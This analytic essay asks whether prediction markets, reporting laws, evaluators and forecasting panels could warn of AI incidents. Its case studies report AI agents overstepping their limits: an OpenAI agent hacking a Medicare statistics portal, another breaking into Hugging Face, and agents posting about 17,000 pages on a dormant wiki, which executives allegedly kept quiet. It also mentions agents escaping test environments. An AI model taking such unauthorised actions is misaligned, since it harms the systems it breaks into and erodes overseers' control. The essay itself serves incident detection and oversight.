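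Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) recorded a price of 41 cents around 24 June, with only about $40 traded in the previous 24 hours. The model returned a day too late for that contract to pay out. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?* (2026) recorded a price of 99 cents on 1 July, up about 75 cents in a day. Anthropic had announced on 30 June that the model would return the next day, so the rise is not good evidence that traders anticipated the return. The contract was also only a day old, so the earlier price of about 24 cents may have been somebody's opening offer.

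### Incidents that have already happened

The Medicare breach shows how long an AI incident can stay hidden. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
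|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, hacks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 92 |
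| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and possibly no one knew about it until the review reached the right run. If Polymarket had listed a contract on whether an AI agent would break into a government computer system by 31 July, it would have settled No in early August, six weeks after an agent had done so. More liquidity could not have changed the result, and anyone who later used the settlement to check the calibration of AI contracts would have counted a false No.

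The victim of an AI incident may also learn of it before the company whose AI caused it. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

In a third case, the evidence was public all along. OpenAI's agents wrote about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A group led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published a report on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and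 that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

Of the three cases, the wiki is the most encouraging for using markets as early warning. Anyone who had noticed 17,000 posts on a dormant site could have lawfully bet that a report about rogue agents would appear, and the chance of profit might have led somebody to look sooner.

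### Outages

Traders have little except a base rate to go on when they bet on accidents. Polymarket's contract on a ChatGPT outage by 28 February 2026 drew $99,000 from 365 traders, according to Struct. The price changes in Orrery's *ChatGPT Outage by February 28?* (2026) imply that the contract fell from about 46 cents to about 22 cents over six days, then rose to its last recorded price of 100 cents within a day. A deadline contract behaves this way when traders know roughly how often something breaks but not when it will break next.

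This contract pays only if OpenAI's own status page shows an incident affecting ChatGPT as a partial or full outage when the company marks it as resolved. This unusually precise wording leaves little room for argument, but it lets whoever fills in the status page decide the outcome. The contract would pay nothing for a fault that an engineer records as degraded performance rather than a partial outage.

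### What a warning needs

A market price can warn someone of an AI incident only if six conditions hold.

1. A contract on the incident exists before the public learns of it.
2. Somebody knows about the incident or the danger, or the clues are public.
3. Those people may trade.
4. The incident becomes public before the contract settles, and fits its wording.
5. The price moves while there is still time to respond.
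6. Somebody who can respond sees the price and acts on it.

Even if each condition held seven times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold only about one time in eight.

Contracts on wars often open early enough to give warning because a crisis usually builds in public, although many still open late. AI incidents have less of a build-up. Polymarket listed the Fable 5 contracts after the suspension. Metaculus opened *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"* (2026) after agents attacked Hugging Face. It concerns whether those agents also took the files that make up an OpenAI model, and in September 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. That forecast is useful for judging how bad a known incident was, but it gave no advance notice of the attack.

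Someone always knows about an airstrike beforehand, because someone has to order it. There may be no one who knows about an accident in advance, and when an AI agent misbehaves during a test run, the only record may be a log that no one has read. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days or slightly less. A market that would work well for raids can therefore fail to give warning of an AI incident.

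People with inside knowledge of an AI incident are often forbidden to trade on it. OpenAI's rules bar staff from using confidential information in prediction markets, and Kalshi and Polymarket also prohibit such trading. If staff obey, only public clues or trades by rule-breakers can raise the price. Soldiers have broken similar rules by betting on raids, but the price was typically still low the day before a strike.

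Strikes also become public quickly because explosions are hard to hide, so a contract on a strike by Friday rarely settles No by mistake. A contract on an AI breach can settle No even though the breach happened, as the hypothetical Medicare contract would have.

Timing is harder to judge because no study has measured how prices in AI-incident markets move before an incident. The agent in Australia needed little time. After failing to get into another agency's site, it turned to the Medicare portal and got in at about four or five in the morning. Checking a market price once a day would not have given useful warning.

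The last condition may be the weakest. OpenAI sent Services Australia a signed email that explicitly described the flaw and offered evidence. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, and it took another week to reach the prime minister's office. Since the agency took nine days to pass on a direct warning from the company responsible, it is unlikely to respond within hours to a price of 17 cents on a betting site.

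### When early word helps attackers

Publicity about some AI incidents does harm. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word had leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers using AI would work out the flaws first. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

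Suppose an exchange had listed a contract on whether a critical PHP flaw would emerge by the end of October, and someone who knew about the audits had pushed the price from 5 to 50 cents. Site owners would have learned that something was wrong but not what to fix, while attackers would have learned which software to examine. That would have helped attackers a great deal, because AI models can search code cheaply.

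Early notice still had some value, since a site owner can limit access without a fix. Whether a contract helps defenders more than attackers depends on how precise it is. A contract on "a critical flaw in widely used web software" gives attackers almost nothing, but it also gives the owner of a particular site little reason to act. A vague warning is more useful before an air raid, because a family that knows only that bombs may fall tonight can still go to a shelter. An exchange that wants to warn people about software flaws should therefore avoid naming a product until its maintainers have released a fix.

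### What people can bet on

Most existing questions about AI concern company decisions or disasters years away. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, describes a Kalshi contract on whether a major AI company will pause research for safety reasons before 2027. The contract resolves on verification by *The New York Times*, so traders are in effect betting on whether the newspaper will publish such a story. Traders have also pointed out that companies often delay a model for safety reasons without announcing a pause.

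Metaculus has broader questions, including one about an AI system that scams someone without being instructed to. Hawaii Department of Labor's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going* (2026) uses that question as a classroom exercise. An older question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), was about a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack.

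Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers only companies worth over $10 billion whose own staff started the agent, so a break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face, would not seem to count. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is broken down by year and counts each death as $10 million of losses. There are also small markets on outages, such as one that Struct lists on the number of days in June with a ChatGPT outage.

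| Question | Site | Trading or forecasters | Price or forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outage by 28 February 2026 | Polymarket | $99,000, 365 traders | 100 cents at the end | Outage occurred |
| ChatGPT outage on exactly 3 days in June 2026 | Polymarket | $455, 31 traders | | |
| Research pause by a major AI company before 2027 | Kalshi | about $27,000 by February 2026 | | Open |
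| Uninstructed AI scam before 2030 | Metaculus | | 99% in June 2026 | Open |
| $1 billion disaster from an AI cyberattack before 2025 | Metaculus | 84 forecasters | 1% | No |
| Big company seriously damaged by its own AI agent in 2026 | Manifold | very few traders | 21% in April 2026 | Open |
| AI incident with $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2026 | Manifold | | 25% in October 2025 | Open |

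These results are too few to assess calibration. A 1% forecast on a question that resolves No could come from a good forecaster or from somebody who always answers 1%.

The prices also contain almost no information about dates. A 99% chance of an AI scam between June 2026 and the end of 2029 works out to about 2.5% a week if the risk is spread evenly. The Manifold ladder on large losses gave a 25% chance by the end of 2026, rising at each following year-end to 45%, 54%, 62% and 71% by the end of 2030. Those prices imply a risk of between 16% and 27% in each year if no such loss has happened before, so no year is far more dangerous than the rest. A government could use that to decide how much to spend on preparation, but not whether to staff a control room on a particular weekend.

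In May 2025, traders in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* put a 46% chance on a cybersecurity incident directly attributable to a misaligned agent, meaning one pursuing aims its operators didn't intend. They took the danger seriously more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could not have known from the price to watch its servers in July 2026.

Markets on company launches attract far more money than markets on AI incidents, and their deadlines are much closer together. Around the start of August 2026, Struct showed Polymarket prices for the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 of 2 cents by 7 August, 33 cents by 31 August, 71 cents by 30 September and 89 cents by the end of the year. Of the AI markets, this series comes closest to what an early warning system would need, but it tracks a product launch rather than an incident.

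### Bets by AI company staff

The evidence of insider trading at AI companies is also about launches. In early 2026 Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the company had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a *Wired* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not named the person or described the trades.

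Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the financial data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, or about two a month. The company looked at each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Some of the 77 are probably innocent, because a launch also attracts new users with no inside knowledge.

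The Information reported that a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The bets were well timed, but rumours about AI models circulate widely, and a bettor who followed them closely could have made the same trade.

Markets on AI launches attract insiders because so much money is bet on them. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in a week. Somebody who knew about a hidden breach would have had much less to gain. With 10,000 Yes shares on offer at 5 cents, a winning bet would have made $9,500, and OpenAI's staff would have risked well-paid jobs to make it. At least some people at the company knew about the Medicare breach for six weeks before Albanese announced it, but they could have profited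 from betting on it only if a market had offered a contract.

Even when a leak about an AI model's launch moves a prediction market, it is of little use as a safety warning. Customers may want to know the release date, but a hospital needs to know if an AI agent has got into its records. A rise in the price of launch contracts could matter to safety only if the model itself were dangerous, and then people would need to know what it can do.

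### When a warning is worth acting on

Someone who watches these prices still has to decide whether to act. Suppose a response costs *C* and averts a loss of *L* if the warning is right. If a share *q* of the warnings are right, the average warning is worth *qL* − *C*, so responding pays only when

*L* / *C* > 1 / *q*.

The best figure for *q* comes from conflicts. When Fan and colleagues used whole deadline ladders and set the threshold to catch half of the cases, 26.5% of warnings were right. At that rate, responding to a warning is worthwhile only if the response would avert a loss of more than about 3.8 times its cost (1/0.265).

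A hospital group that lets AI agents work in its records might spend $200,000 on overtime if it disconnected them for a week. At that cost, acting on every such warning would pay off only if each correct one saved more than about $755,000. If disconnecting the agents prevented only half of the damage, the total damage would have to exceed about $1.5 million.

The figure of 3.8 is an average over all the warnings, and the lowest-priced ones are right less often. A hospital whose loss would be only four times the cost of acting on a warning should therefore wait for a higher price. If the threshold is raised to 50 cents, 44.5% of warnings are right and the required ratio falls to about 2.2, but the ladder catches only 18.8% of the cases.

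The 26.5% precision may be much too optimistic for AI incidents because precision depends on how often the event happens. In the conflict data, an event followed within a week on 3.9% of days. When set to catch half of those days, the ladder also raised false alarms on about 5.7% of the other days. If AI contracts had the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would vary with how common incidents are, as follows.

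| Chance of an incident in a given week | Share of warnings that are right | Loss averted must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 3.9% (conflict ladders) | 26.5% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 8% | 12 |

There is no good estimate of the weekly chance of a specific kind of AI incident, such as a breach of a health system, but it is probably nearer to 1% than to 10%. Markets may also detect a smaller share of AI incidents than of conflicts, because conflict ladders cover crises already in the news, where traders can follow troop movements and threats. Fan and colleagues leave non-geopolitical events to future work.

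Hidden incidents make it hard to measure what share of warnings are correct. If traders had grown suspicious in July 2026 and raised the price of a contract on a government breach, the contract would still have settled No, and the correct warning would have been counted as a false alarm. The same would happen if a company saw the price, checked its agents and stopped an incident in time. Wars pose this problem too, but a company can switch off an agent far more easily than a government can prevent a war.

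Low-effort responses avoid most of these difficulties. Reading new messages in an agency's security inbox every hour for a week after prices rise takes little staff time, so even a warning that is right one time in fifty could be worth having.

### Reporting laws

Several state laws address the same problem by requiring companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). It will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's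 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

If the reporting period had started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, so either limit would have saved between two and four weeks. No prediction market has been shown to save as much time. But the reports go to state authorities, who would then have to tell the Australian government, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten the 54 days before it.

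The laws also let companies decide, at least at first, whether an event counts as an incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the day after it started working with Hugging Face on the break-in, following its usual procedure for security incidents. It treated the wiki posts as another example of misalignment, similar to cases it had already published, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI has promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. California's whistleblower protections may also help, since the staff who knew about the wiki went to reporters.

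### Evaluators and forecasters

Outside evaluators with access to a company's systems could find hidden incidents that traders can't. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

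An evaluator reading the logs in late June might have found the Medicare breach before OpenAI's own review did. But a handful of people can't read billions of runs, and anyone who found the breach would have had to negotiate what to publish and when. Evaluators are a better source than markets on what a company's agents have done, but they have no particular advantage in predicting whether a government will order a model off the market.

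Standing panels of forecasters are better suited to long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. A 50% chance spread evenly over that period is about one in 1,800 for any particular week. The Medicare breach came nine days after the survey closed, though it was much smaller than the disasters the panel had in mind.

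A permanent forecasting team could update a fixed list of questions every day and ask companies about anything unusual. It would cost more than reading a market price, but it would already be in place before an incident. Its members could also explain their reasoning, which matters to an official who has to justify shutting something down.

### Designing a market for warnings

The most important change needed to make existing markets useful for early warning is to keep contracts open at all times. An exchange could list a dozen standard questions, such as whether an AI agent will gain unauthorised access to a government or hospital system, each with rolling deadlines of 7, 30 and 90 days. Traders could then bet before anyone had heard of a particular incident, and readers could see the estimated chance for the coming week directly.

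Each question needs a rule for incidents that surface late. A contract on whether a breach *happens* by 31 July should stay unsettled for perhaps 120 days afterwards, enough to cover the 97 days of the Medicare case. At 4% interest, tying up a dollar for 120 days costs about 1.3 cents, which is most of the 2-cent profit from selling a contract priced at 3 cents but worth 1 cent. The exchange should therefore pay interest on the stakes.

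Another rule would pay if a breach becomes public by the deadline. It settles quickly and avoids wrongly resolving No when a breach hasn't come to light, but the price then depends on how open companies are as well as how their agents behave. Listing this contract alongside one on whether a breach occurs would separate the two factors. If traders thought a breach 10% likely this month but public news of one only 3% likely, the gap would show how much they expected companies to hide or miss.

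Few people would trade on the timing of AI incidents without a subsidy. With Hanson's automated market maker, the most a sponsor can lose is *b* × ln(1/*p*), where *b* sets the market's depth and *p* is the opening price of the outcome that happens. Suppose *b* is $10,000 and a 90-day question opens with 2% on an incident in the first week and 80% on no incident. The sponsor would lose at most about $39,000 if an incident came in the first week, and about $2,200 if none came. A regulator could afford dozens of these questions. But a prankster or a rival company could move the first week's price from 2 to 20 cents for only about $2,000, so the sponsor would need a much larger *b* before anyone should act on a jump.

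Real-money contracts on AI incidents would reward people for causing them. The danger is greater than with war because hardly anyone can launch an airstrike to win a bet, while a person with a laptop might trick an agent into misbehaving or get past a model's safeguards. Identity checks would deter some people, and the exchange could refuse contracts on anything a single user can bring about.

A market inside the company avoids much of this. Staff would trade in points on questions such as whether the security team will log an agent's escape from its test environment in the next week. The company's own incident log would settle them, so the Medicare question could have settled in August. An employee who was afraid to challenge an executive could still move a price, provided that managers couldn't see who made each trade. The main weakness is that few people may read the market, as happened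 with the intelligence agencies' market. A company that didn't want bad news could also close it, so an outside evaluator should be able to see it.

### Why markets still deserve a place

Laws, evaluators and internal markets all depend on a company noticing an incident, recording it or giving outsiders access, but traders on a public market don't. The German wiki is the best example, because the evidence was in a public edit history while OpenAI said nothing. A standing contract would have offered a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to whoever looked first, which could have paid for some of the work that researchers did for free.

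Markets can also estimate consequences quickly once an event is public. According to Alexander, when the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", Polymarket's price for the company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90 to 76 cents, then recovered to 83. Traders put the chance of the label surviving in court at 28%. Customers deciding whether to switch suppliers could get a rough answer from people with money at stake. The Fable 5 ladder provided a similar guide in June, though it was off by a week.

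Market prices probably work best as warnings when people can check them. If a contract about a breached hospital system jumps from 2 to 20 cents, that is a good reason for an evaluator to ask for last night's logs, which take little effort to read and can show whether there are signs of a breach. The jump alone is too weak a reason to disconnect every agent.
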